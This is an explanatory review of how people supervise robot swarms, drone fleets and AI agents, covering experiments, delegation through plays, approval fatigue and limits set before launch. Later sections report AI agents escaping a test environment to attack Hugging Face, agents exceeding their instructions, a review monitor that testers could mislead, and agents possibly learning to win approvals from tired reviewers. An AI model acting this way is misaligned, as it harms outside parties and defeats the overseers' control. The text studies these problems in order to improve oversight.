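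In a 2013 experiment reported in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people, mostly students, command simulated robots in one of two ways. Some drew a rectangle around a group of robots and chose one of seven behaviours for them. The others placed beacons that triggered the same behaviours. The robots collected information from targets that appeared at random. The information decayed while no robot was collecting it, and the robots had to stay linked by radio to a base. After 25 minutes of training, everyone completed seven five-minute missions on maps that ranged from open ground to a maze of obstacles.

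In missions with 100 robots, people who selected robots scored 779 on average, compared with 627 for those who placed beacons. The selection users gave more instructions (56 compared with 39), but each instruction reached fewer robots (10 compared with 30). Among beacon users, those whose instructions reached more robots tended to score lower (correlation −0.45). Kolling and colleagues suggest that beacons take more training, especially because mistakes with them last longer.

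The experiment also tested whether constant effort is enough as a swarm grows. In some missions, the researchers varied the number of robots from 50 to 200 and made each robot weaker in the larger swarms to keep total capability about the same. People did not give more instructions to larger swarms, and each instruction reached more robots, so their control was less precise. By the study's regression estimates, scores fell by about 120 points with selection and 220 with beacons when the swarm grew from 50 to 200 robots, while the scores of an automated swarm did not change significantly. With 200 robots, people who gave more selection instructions tended to score much higher, so the large swarms seem to have needed more attention than they received.

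The next table compares both methods with robots that received no orders and moved at random, and with the best of four automated search programs on each map. The figures are the average share of the available information that 100 robots collected.

| Map | Selection | Beacons | No orders | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
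| Cluttered | 36% | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Structured | 35% | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| Cluttered and structured | 37% | 34% | 35% | 61% |

On the open map, people would have done better to leave the robots alone. On the last three maps, their results did not differ significantly from random movement. Practice may help, since someone who had worked on the interface collected 72% on the open map using selection. The search programs also had an advantage because Kolling and colleagues had written them specifically for this task, while the people had only general-purpose behaviours.

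Performance dropped less with human control than with random movement when the surroundings became harder. Between the open and structured maps, the share collected fell from 49% to 35% when people used selection to control the robots, and from 64% to 29% when the robots moved randomly without orders. This supports giving the operator a way to redirect the group when conditions change, but not having them command it all the time.

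### Steering leaders

When a group has leaders, the operator controls one robot or a few, and the other robots respond to these leaders as neighbours. Steering a leader with a joystick is much like flying a single drone, so the operator can correct the leader's course quickly and exactly. The rest of the group receives the correction later and in a weaker form.

Suppose five robots stand in a line, all facing 0 degrees. The operator turns the robot at one end, the leader, to 90 degrees and holds it there. In each round, the other four robots simultaneously turn to the mean of their own heading and those of their immediate neighbours. In the first round, the robot next to the leader averages 90, 0 and 0, and turns to 30 degrees. The other three average only zeros and do not move.

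| Round | Follower 1 | Follower 2 | Follower 3 | Follower 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 40° | 10° | 0° | 0° |
| 3 | 47° | 17° | 3° | 0° |
| 10 | 64° | 42° | 27° | 20° |
| 20 | 74° | 60° | 51° | 47° |

After three rounds, the command has barely reached the far end. The last robot does not complete half the turn until the twentieth round, and a longer line would take longer. If a round takes one second and the line has to turn within ten seconds, the operator fails even though the leader responded instantly.

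A second leader at the far end would help. With both end robots held at 90 degrees, the three between them reach 50, 33 and 50 degrees after three rounds. The designer could instead let robots recognise a leader's heading and copy it without averaging. If each robot also passed the heading on, marked with its source, the original line would finish turning in four rounds.

Kolling and colleagues' survey reports that, in tests, operators had better control when robots could identify a leader and follow it explicitly than when leaders influenced only the average. Averaging worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors, probably because a robot that copies a single reading also copies its error, while averaging dilutes it.

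Leaders can also pull a group apart if they move too far from the others. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) addresses this by pairing software that keeps simulated drones connected with a control handle that can push back against the operator's hand. The push grows stronger as the connections weaken, so the operator can feel a problem while looking at something else and might notice sooner that the group is about to split.

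Bernard applied the idea to three forms of control. The operator could fly one leader while the rest followed to stay connected, move a virtual point that pulled chosen drones as if by springs, or command the centre of the group to move, rotate, expand or contract the whole formation. Twenty people tried each form with and without the feedback. With it, they were faster when flying one leader and explored a larger area when commanding the whole formation. They also found the virtual point more effective with feedback, but their times did not change significantly. Because each form had its own task, the results do not establish which form is best.

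### When one member is faulty

Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019) argue in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* that an operator who can only control the group as a whole cannot deal with individual failures, a bad division of tasks, or errors that spread from one robot to another. Suppose one of forty drones has a faulty compass and heads toward an airport. If the operator orders the group to fly north, the faulty drone flies in whatever direction its compass shows as north. If the operator changes a parameter to deal with that drone, the behavior of all forty changes.

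One tablet interface for robots that push objects across a floor combines levels of abstraction, which are the units an operator can see or command. The operator drags a virtual copy of an object to its destination, and the robots arrange themselves around the object and push it there. The operator can also drag a single robot to a new position or assign it to another object. While that robot moves, the rest of its team stops and waits, so each correction delays the team's work.

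A preliminary test with five robots and two objects showed why the second kind of command can be necessary. One object had only one robot, which could not move it alone. In most of the ten trials, that object would have stayed where it was if a person had not reassigned robots that had finished with the other one.

Ten newcomers then used the interface to move one object. They needed a median of 52 interactions when they could command only individual robots, but just one when they could also command the object, and they found the work less demanding. The reduction seems to come mainly from commanding the object, since a single interaction leaves no room for adjusting robots as well. The study did not test commanding the object alone, and the task did not require repairing a faulty robot. The results therefore support setting goals through the environment more strongly than they support combining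 this with control of individual robots.

That result appears to conflict with the foraging experiment, where controlling robots through the environment did worse. Patel and colleagues had suspected that the earlier finding might depend on the task, and the difference between the tasks makes this plausible. An object to be moved has one destination, which the operator can specify once. Foraging targets appeared all over the map every few seconds, so a beacon that helped with one target soon hindered work on the next.

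A more recent design combines commands to the environment with commands to small groups. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people guided robots toward a target past hazards. The 20 simulated robots could find the target themselves but did not know where the hazards were, according to a companion paper, *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025). The operator received messages about the hazards and could mark them for the robots by tapping squares on a map, or swipe to push nearby robots in some direction.

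At least one robot ended up closer to the target in 98% of tasks, and more than half of the robots survived in nearly 94%. Both measures are lenient, since a group could lose nine of twenty robots and still meet them. Groups lost the fewest robots when hazards appeared at scattered points rather than moving or spreading. People improved with practice, but neither paper tests the two kinds of command separately, so it is unclear how much the swipes added.

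#### Letting the group absorb the fault

A different reply is that the operator need not repair every robot if the others can compensate for its faults. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swarm based on honeybees looking for a nest. Robots leave a central hub to search for sites, then return to advertise what they find, spending longer on better sites. Other robots inspect the advertised sites for themselves, and the group moves to a site when enough robots support it. A robot with a bad sensor may advertise a poor site, but others can reject it after inspecting it.

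One study ran 30 trials with 100 robots in each of ten environments. In eight environments, most robots, on average, settled on the best site. In the other two, about 70% settled on a worse site that was closer to the hub. In one of the eight, nearly 40% of the robots were lost in traps along the way, though the group still chose the best site. Such losses may be acceptable for very cheap robots but would not be for delivery drones.

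An operator who knew about the traps or the better site could help. But an operator with complete control can also send every robot to the wrong place, so a swarm designed to survive individual failures would depend on one person. Crandall and colleagues therefore propose *shared control*, in which robots weigh the operator's input along with what they learn from their surroundings and each other. The operator can place virtual attractors and repellents, but each robot has some chance of ignoring them. Each attractor or repellent also expires, and the operator must wait before placing another. If the operator misjudges a site or stops paying attention, some robots can still find a better one.

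The same safeguards weaken correct orders. If each robot had a 30% chance of ignoring a repellent around a trap, about 30 of every 100 robots heading toward it would carry on. Giving the operator more influence would save some of them but also make the operator's mistakes more harmful. Crandall and colleagues expect fault tolerance to fall as the operator's influence rises, though they do not know how steeply. They presented the interface as a preliminary design, before testing it with users.

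Shared control suits decisions that the group can revise, such as where to search next, but it is much less suited to handling the drone with the faulty compass. The other thirty-nine drones may complete their deliveries without that drone, but it will still reach the airport unless the operator or an onboard safeguard can stop it individually.

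## The case for delegating goals

If one drone in a fleet of forty has a faulty compass, it needs its own order, but a single order can cover the other thirty-nine. People who manage trained staff regularly give both kinds of order. A fire chief can send a crew to search a building, tell them to start on the top floor, and call one firefighter back from a weak staircase. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that operators should be able to instruct automation in much the same way, choosing each time how much to specify and leaving the software to work out the rest.

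Miller and Parasuraman redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular tasks, rather than one setting for a whole system. For example, delivery drones might choose their own routes but wait for approval before landing in a new place.

The comparison with staff holds only if the software has the knowledge to do the work. Miller writes in *Delegation Architectures* that the operator also has to know what the software can't do, and give it more explicit instructions where its ability is in doubt. That may be hard, since Perkins and colleagues found that fan-out falls when people misjudge what their robots can do.

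### What a play contains

A *play* is a named, prepared plan that the operator can call and adjust before the agents carry it out. The name comes from team sports. A quarterback can direct a whole team with a few words because every player has already learned the play. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) replace the players' shared knowledge with a tree of tasks that both the operator and a planning program can use.

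Their example is a mission for unmanned combat aircraft. At the top of the tree, the operator chooses among a patrol, an air attack and a ground attack. A ground attack always includes flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and may include suppressing air defences. If it does, the plan must use artillery, a decoy or an auxiliary attack, the only methods the tree permits for that task. The tree also requires the aircraft to take off first and, if they assemble in the air, to do so before flying to the objective. Tasks have parameters, such as the objective's location, that somebody has to fill in.

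A useful plan specifies the choices that matter to the operator and leaves the rest open. Miller and colleagues point out that a complete plan for a flight would include details like a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a particular fraction of a second, and would be out of date before the aircraft took off.

Miller also distinguishes giving a plan from giving a goal. Agents that receive a plan should follow it whatever the outcome, or report that they can't. Agents that receive a goal may use any available means to reach it, and should report if none will work. For example, drones ordered to search an area finish searching it even if one finds the missing hiker in the first minute, whereas drones ordered to find the hiker can stop once they do. The operator can add things the agents must do or avoid, or a *policy* that ranks outcomes for situations too varied to plan for. Miller's prototypes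 accepted plans and added requirements but not goals as such, though he thought supporting goals would need only a slight change to the task tree.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose an operator wants to search 12 square kilometres of moorland for a hiker. They call "search area", draw the boundary on a map and select four drones. They could also choose a search pattern or set a deadline, but they leave both to the planner.

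The planner chooses parallel strips, divides them among the drones and adds the flights out and back. It then checks whether the plan is feasible. Each drone can search for 30 minutes on one charge and cover 1.8 square kilometres in that time, so four drones can cover only 7.2 square kilometres. The planner reports the shortfall. The operator could accept a smaller area, but adds three drones instead, which raises the total to 12.6. They check the routes on the map and approve the plan.

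In Miller and colleagues' design, a separate program called the event handler makes small adjustments once the drones are flying. It reacts from moment to moment and passes instructions to the ordinary control software. If a gust pushes a drone off its strip, the event handler can bring it back without involving the operator.

Now suppose one drone's camera fails after 15 minutes of searching. The seven drones have covered 6.3 square kilometres, which leaves 5.7. The other six can cover only 5.4 before they have to return. Changing their routes won't make up the difference, so the operator has to decide whether to launch another drone or leave 0.3 square kilometres unsearched. For live missions, Miller would have the planner keep checking whether the plan can still succeed and report when it can't. Without that check, the operator might learn about the shortfall only after the drones had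 landed.

Calling a play can take very few commands. In one prototype, an operator planning an attack on an airfield had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could then let the software finish the plan. Miller reports that as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. But the prototype was for planning before a mission, when nobody has to notice a problem or understand what the aircraft are already doing, so this result doesn't show how quickly someone could correct a plan in flight.

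### Where the operator can step in

The operator can enter the tree at any level the designer has exposed. In the moorland search, the levels might look like this:

| Level of the tree | Possible order | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whole play | Search this area | Pattern, division of work, routes |
| Method | Search in parallel strips | Which drone flies which strip |
| One drone's task | Drone 3 takes the strip by the river | Route and timing |
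| One movement | Drone 3 lands now | Motor speeds and balance |

High-level orders are quick but imprecise. Miller and colleagues give the example of a pilot who orders an unmanned aircraft to "reconnoiter" an area. The order takes only a moment to give, but it leaves the path and speed to the aircraft's software. A pilot who cares about the path has to spend longer specifying it.

The designer also decides how detailed the operator's commands can be. Miller and colleagues set the limit at the lowest-level task that an operator can or would want to command, and leave details below that, such as trim tabs and fuel injectors, to the software. Ordering the drone with the faulty compass to fly to a safe point may be useless, but landing doesn't depend on the compass. If the designer left out the landing order because operators would rarely need it, the operator could diagnose the fault correctly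 and still have no way to stop the drone.

Delegation also affects what the operator needs to see. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. He proposes matching the automation's reports to the operator's instructions. An operator who assigned drone 3 to a particular strip will want to know if it leaves that strip, while one who asked only for a search of the area may be better served by a warning that the search is running late.

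### Who should set the level

The Playbook approach is a form of *adaptable automation*, in which the person decides how much to delegate, whereas in *adaptive automation* the system decides. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as changing their behaviour to meet users' needs, often without explicit instructions. An adaptive fleet might begin approving its own route changes when three drones are already waiting for the operator.

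The case for adaptive automation is that deciding what to delegate takes work, and the operator has the least time for it when delegating would help most. Hussein and Abbass note this criticism of adaptable systems. Adaptive systems can also give work back to the operator. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, researchers introduced adaptive automation because people's performance fell quickly when they only monitored, and early versions periodically gave them small manual tasks.

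In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) explain that mission events, a model of the operator, or live measurements of the operator's performance or physiology could trigger a change in the level of automation. They report that results from simulated reconnaissance missions support using adaptive automation to improve performance, balance workload and raise situation awareness.

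The case against delegating goals is that the operator is responsible for the mission but no longer controls who does what. Critics also worry that delegation makes the system less predictable. When a drone turns unexpectedly, the operator has to consider whether the cause is the wind, an earlier order or a change in the drone's authority. Checking for a change in authority makes the problem take longer to understand, even if the change was meant to save time.

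*Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation, finds that it reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. Much seems to depend on what triggers a change in the level of automation. People's trust holds up better when the trigger is an event or the person's state, and when they can see the change and quickly override it. Switching because someone has performed badly is riskier, especially if the timing is poor or the reason is hidden. The review also cites experiments in which people under high stress used more active strategies, and felt more confident, when they controlled the level themselves. This is some evidence that busy operators are not always better off when the software decides for them.

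Hussein and Abbass describe mixed systems that combine the two approaches. The software sets the level only in special circumstances, such as a hard time limit, and the person sets it otherwise. For example, an operator might normally decide who reroutes the delivery drones, but the software would make that decision if a drone came within a minute of the airport. The operator still makes most decisions, and the system doesn't rely on them to respond quickly when a late decision would be useless.

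More choice does not always help, however. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation no more accurately when they could choose how much information it displayed about itself than when that setting was fixed. The result concerns displays rather than control, but it is a reason to test whether flexibility helps.

### The RoboFlag experiments

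In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook with a simulated game of capture the flag. One person supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the experiment, the operator could call plays, steer robots manually by setting points for them to travel to, or do both.

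In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when people couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. Together, these results are a good reason to keep manual controls alongside the plays.

Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes the eight interfaces compared in the third experiment. The simplest commands sent robots to chosen points. Plays made them circle in defence, circle in offence or patrol the border. "Super-plays" combined several plays into an offensive, defensive or mixed strategy for a group. Each of the four restricted interfaces offered one kind of command, which applied either to one robot at a time or to all of them. The four flexible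 interfaces let people choose how many robots to command, and the most flexible one also offered all three kinds of command.

People performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared with eight. Furukawa, who worked on the study, says in one place that the benefit was eliminated and in another that it was "somewhat reduced". The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but doubling a small team was enough to weaken the main advantage of flexible delegation.

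Furukawa suspected that choosing among so many options took too much effort with eight robots. He built a computer model of the operator's work and ran 1,000 simulations for each interface and team size, each covering 60 seconds of play. The estimated workload was higher with eight robots, and particularly high for the interface that offered every option.

This agrees with the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because Furukawa built much of the result into the model. He assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, and that eight robots make manual intervention about twice as likely. For example, he raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.4 for point-to-point commands to a chosen group. When the model underestimated the workload of commanding all the robots together, he changed its assumptions and got a closer match.

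Participants reported more workload with eight robots than with four. But they also reported more when they had only point-to-point commands than when they had plays, so removing the plays would probably increase workload further. It might be better to show the operator of a large team a short list of plays first and keep the finer controls one step away.

### Larger and more varied fleets

The US Air Force took the approach further in a control station called IMPACT. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype in which one operator called plays for a dozen simulated vehicles of different types defending a military base. Software assigned vehicles, planned routes and recommended courses of action.

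Draper and colleagues report that the evaluation supported the approach for managing all twelve vehicles effectively. That goes beyond the eight identical robots in RoboFlag, but the two results are hard to compare because RoboFlag isolated the choice of commands, while the IMPACT evaluation tested the whole station and didn't separate the effect of the plays from that of the planning software. A capable planner may have made up for the difficulties that appeared with eight robots.

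With the planner, operators also spend less time making plans and more time judging them. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes similar base-defence experiments in which an agent proposed plans and people had to pick the best one, given the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities.

In field exercises with a swarm of 100 vehicles, the commander selected a play and made minor adjustments, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. On 19 November 2026, the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme to develop software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. In January, it had opened a challenge for companies to demonstrate software that works with many kinds of vehicle. Senior Chief Petty Officer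 Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL involved in the work, said the new capabilities reduce operators' workload, but the department's statement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), included no performance figures. The department says it will publish the results when the challenge ends.

### When no play fits

A play prepares agents for a situation that somebody foresaw, and it may work badly in any other. The strip pattern in the moorland search works well if the hiker has stopped moving, but if she keeps walking, she can cross from an unsearched strip into one the drones have finished, and they may never find her. The planner won't reject this plan, because the drones have enough charge and the strips cover the whole area. Miller and colleagues promise only that a plan is feasible given the planner's information about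 the constraints, not that it suits the situation.

Supporters of delegation reply that this is why operators need the lower levels of the tree. An operator who suspects the hiker is moving could send two drones to watch the paths and leave the others on their strips. The second RoboFlag experiment supports this, as does Furukawa's observation that suboptimal automation and unexpected events did more harm when interfaces were less flexible.

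In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2012), Cummings, How and colleagues had people guide automated planners for a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. Human involvement seems worthwhile when the plan needs correcting, but much less so when the plan is sound and only the calculations are difficult.

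*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes a study by Calhoun and others in which pilots could switch among four modes of control, from manual to high-level plays. The approach looked promising, but the pilots wanted even more flexibility, including several modes within one task. In *Designing by Degree*, specialists who considered an uncrewed naval vessel also preferred a pattern that mixed levels of automation to one that delegated only tasks or only goals. These preferences don't measure performance, but they come from people who know the work.

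Lower-level controls help only if the operator notices that the play is failing. An operator who let the planner choose the strips may never have considered what the pattern assumes about the hiker, which is the out-of-the-loop problem again.

A study by Rovira and others suggests that people can easily accept a bad plan. As Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe it, people in a simulated battle matched friendly units to enemy targets and received one of four kinds of help. Some received facts about the possible pairings, such as the distances between units. Others received a ranked list of every option, the three best options, or a single recommendation. The help was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

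Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three conditions that ranked or selected options, but not in the condition that only supplied facts. The fall was steeper when the software was usually right. Offering alternative plans may not protect operators much if the software also ranks them, since even people who saw every option did badly. A planner might do better to show the facts behind a plan, such as how far the hiker could have walked since the search began.

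Asking the planner for new plans more often is another possible remedy, but it can overload the operator. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites an experiment with three rates of replanning, in which rapid replanning could raise workload enough to worsen the whole system's performance. The operator has to check each new plan, which can replace one they have only just understood.

### Orders in ordinary language

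Learning a playbook takes time, and finding the right entry in a menu uses up part of the intervention window. With a language model, the operator can avoid both by saying or typing what they want, which the model turns into a plan for the group. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that large language models have shown promise in robotics by making it easier to specify goals accurately and interactively.

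The translation can go wrong in ways that a menu prevents. If an operator says "search the moor north of the river, but stay clear of the airport", the model might choose the wrong play, mark the wrong side of the river, or omit the airport restriction. A task tree would catch some of these mistakes, because the designer can require the model to produce a play that exists, with all its parameters filled in, and then run the usual feasibility check. But a search on the wrong side of the river is also a valid play and may be feasible. Omitting the airport restriction could even make the plan easier to carry out.

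Normally only the operator can catch errors of that kind, because catching them requires knowing what the operator intended. The interface can help by drawing the boundary and the forbidden area on the map before the drones leave, so that the operator checks the result against what they meant rather than against the model's paraphrase. This check takes a few seconds, which is acceptable at the start of a search but less so when a drone is a minute from the airport. For urgent orders such as "land now", pressing a button is probably safer than giving the order in a sentence.

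Companies already advertise this kind of control. Independent Robotics says that operators of its console "speak intent" and that the software compiles missions with checkpoints. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't show whether the checkpoints catch mistranslations. A useful trial would include some mistranslated orders and measure both how many of them operators approved and how long operators took. If the trial measured only speed, a system that halved the time to give an order but doubled the number of wrong orders would look excellent.

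### Software agents that delegate to one another

An agent that receives a goal from an operator may delegate parts of it to other agents. An operator might ask one agent to prepare a product release, and that agent might hand the testing to a second agent and the database changes to a third. The operator then supervises a chain of instructions but wrote only the first one.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating divides up the work and also transfers authority and responsibility, so it requires clear roles, boundaries and some basis for trust. They would match supervision to the task, with monitoring that is continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as writing a mathematical proof that software can check, need less trust in the agent. Sending an email outside the company can't be undone, so it needs stricter control than drafting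 one.

An instruction can become distorted as it passes down a long chain of agents, a problem that a single playbook largely avoids. Suppose an operator asks an agent to clear out old test data. The agent tells a second one to delete inactive records, and the second tells a third to empty a table that also contains the records of customers who haven't logged in lately. Each instruction is a plausible reading of the one before it, and none is obviously forbidden. Tomašev and colleagues use *zone of indifference*, a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. If that zone is wide, small misunderstandings can pass quickly down the chain.

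They want agents to stop when an instruction is permitted but ambiguous in context, and either challenge whoever gave it or ask a person to verify it. When conditions are uncertain, they prefer agents to ask for human help as problems arise rather than rely only on checkpoints fixed in advance. This goes further than Miller's scheme, which requires an agent to report an order it can't carry out. The third agent should question the order to empty the table even though it can carry it out.

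Tomašev and colleagues suggest that today's agents may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent because they tend to please and to follow instructions. Their framework is also a proposal, and they consider it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. Even if the third agent is willing to challenge instructions, it will not ask for clarification when it is confident that "inactive" means "unwanted", and the operator may first learn of the mistake from a customer's complaint. Denying the agent permission to delete customer records would have prevented the deletion, however confident the agent was.

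## The case for setting limits before launch

Denying an agent permission to delete customer records works even when the operator is asleep, because somebody made the decision beforehand, perhaps weeks earlier and with colleagues to consult. Sceptics of live supervision want to handle as many dangers as possible with limits set in advance. They argue that agents act faster than people can read, that operators pay less attention as requests repeat, and that a right to intervene is worth little without a real chance to use it.

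### More than anyone can read

The argument about speed is partly arithmetic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, gives this condition for meaningful review:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of outputs that need review in some period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. Suppose 40 coding agents each ask for approval 20 times a day, and checking a request properly takes two minutes. The 800 requests need 1,600 minutes of review, but an operator with six hours for reviewing has only 360. The operator can check 180 requests properly and leave 620 waiting, or spend 27 seconds on each of the 800.

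Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers become lenient under time pressure. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. *Flow-by-Flow* generalises from this to reviewers of AI output. That seems reasonable, though agents, unlike patent applications, can keep acting during the review.

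*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for the point at which agents produce more activity than their overseers can keep up with. Reviewers start to trust the software too much (automation bias). As they tire, they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a failure gets through. The paper draws these mechanisms from earlier research and does not measure when saturation sets in. It therefore supports the claim that scrutiny declines under load better than it supports any particular limit.

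In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further and argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. If so, the out-of-the-loop problem gets worse the longer someone does the job. They cite research on experienced developers who trusted a coding agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is very different from supervising forty agents, so the claim about operators is an inference. They also suggest that companies that train agents on people's approvals could end up with agents that are better at getting tired people to approve. This is also an inference, and they describe the feedback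 loop as potential.

Mitchell and colleagues want limits on what agents may do without approval, but they would also keep live oversight. To support it, they want breaks, job rotation, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that show when a reviewer has stopped looking.

Asking for approval more often may lead to worse outcomes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a person five of an agent's actions to review each day with one that sends five hundred. The second leads to a worse outcome because every request tires the reviewer and makes a careless approval more likely. These results come from modelling, without human subjects.

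### What people do with permission requests

Some of the best data on attention come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its traditional setting asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

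Most permission requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

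Fatigue can explain only part of this, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. The decline is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the beginning. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was studying its own product. Developers protecting their own work might do better, but they would have to do much better to match the automated check.

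People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must have rejected many of those plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. Because an operator's attention is limited, a designer may do better to ask a few substantial questions than hundreds of small ones.

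Users can also interrupt an agent while it is running. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

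That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how much harm users prevented. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Users interrupted another 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The typical turn also lasts only about 45 seconds, as long as the drone operator in the earlier example took to notice the drift and work out its cause. None of these figures is broken down by whether people were running one agent or many.

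### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an outside review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Reading all the messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person more than 24 eight-hour days.

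Lack of time was only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack took place on 11–13 July by OpenAI's account, though the Washington Examiner gives a six-day period. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended by its own account, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

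If the June alert was the first sign, people had two weeks to intervene. They noticed something in that time but judged it not serious enough to act on. A sceptic would say that a rule set beforehand should have paused the evaluation on any such alert, without relying on anyone's judgement. That rule would also have paused it for false alarms, and a pause in June might not have prevented the attack in July. Advocates of limits also have to explain why the existing limits failed, since OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside a test environment.

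### How limits change the intervention window

Barring an agent from an area or withholding a permission can prevent harm without the operator having to react. Software agents are usually confined to a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer system. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. A separate policy determines when the agent has to ask for permission.

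Agents can do much of their work inside such a boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a second agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials, so only three decisions reached a person.

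The second agent is less dependable than a fixed boundary. In tests on synthetic cases, it denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic's check also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

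A physical limit also depends on the equipment that enforces it. A no-fly boundary around the airport would stop the drone with the faulty compass if the drone checks its position by satellite, but it might fail if the drone estimates its position from its compass heading.

Limits on time and spending cap the total harm, though they do not prevent the first harm. An agent that spends $5 a minute on computing, with a limit of $200, stops after 40 minutes whether or not anyone is watching. Forty such agents could still spend $8,000, so the group needs its own limit. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on the number of agents and the resources they use, and a fixed lifespan for each agent so that it cannot run indefinitely after its supervising agent shuts down. Limits on the number of steps are already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems,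 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

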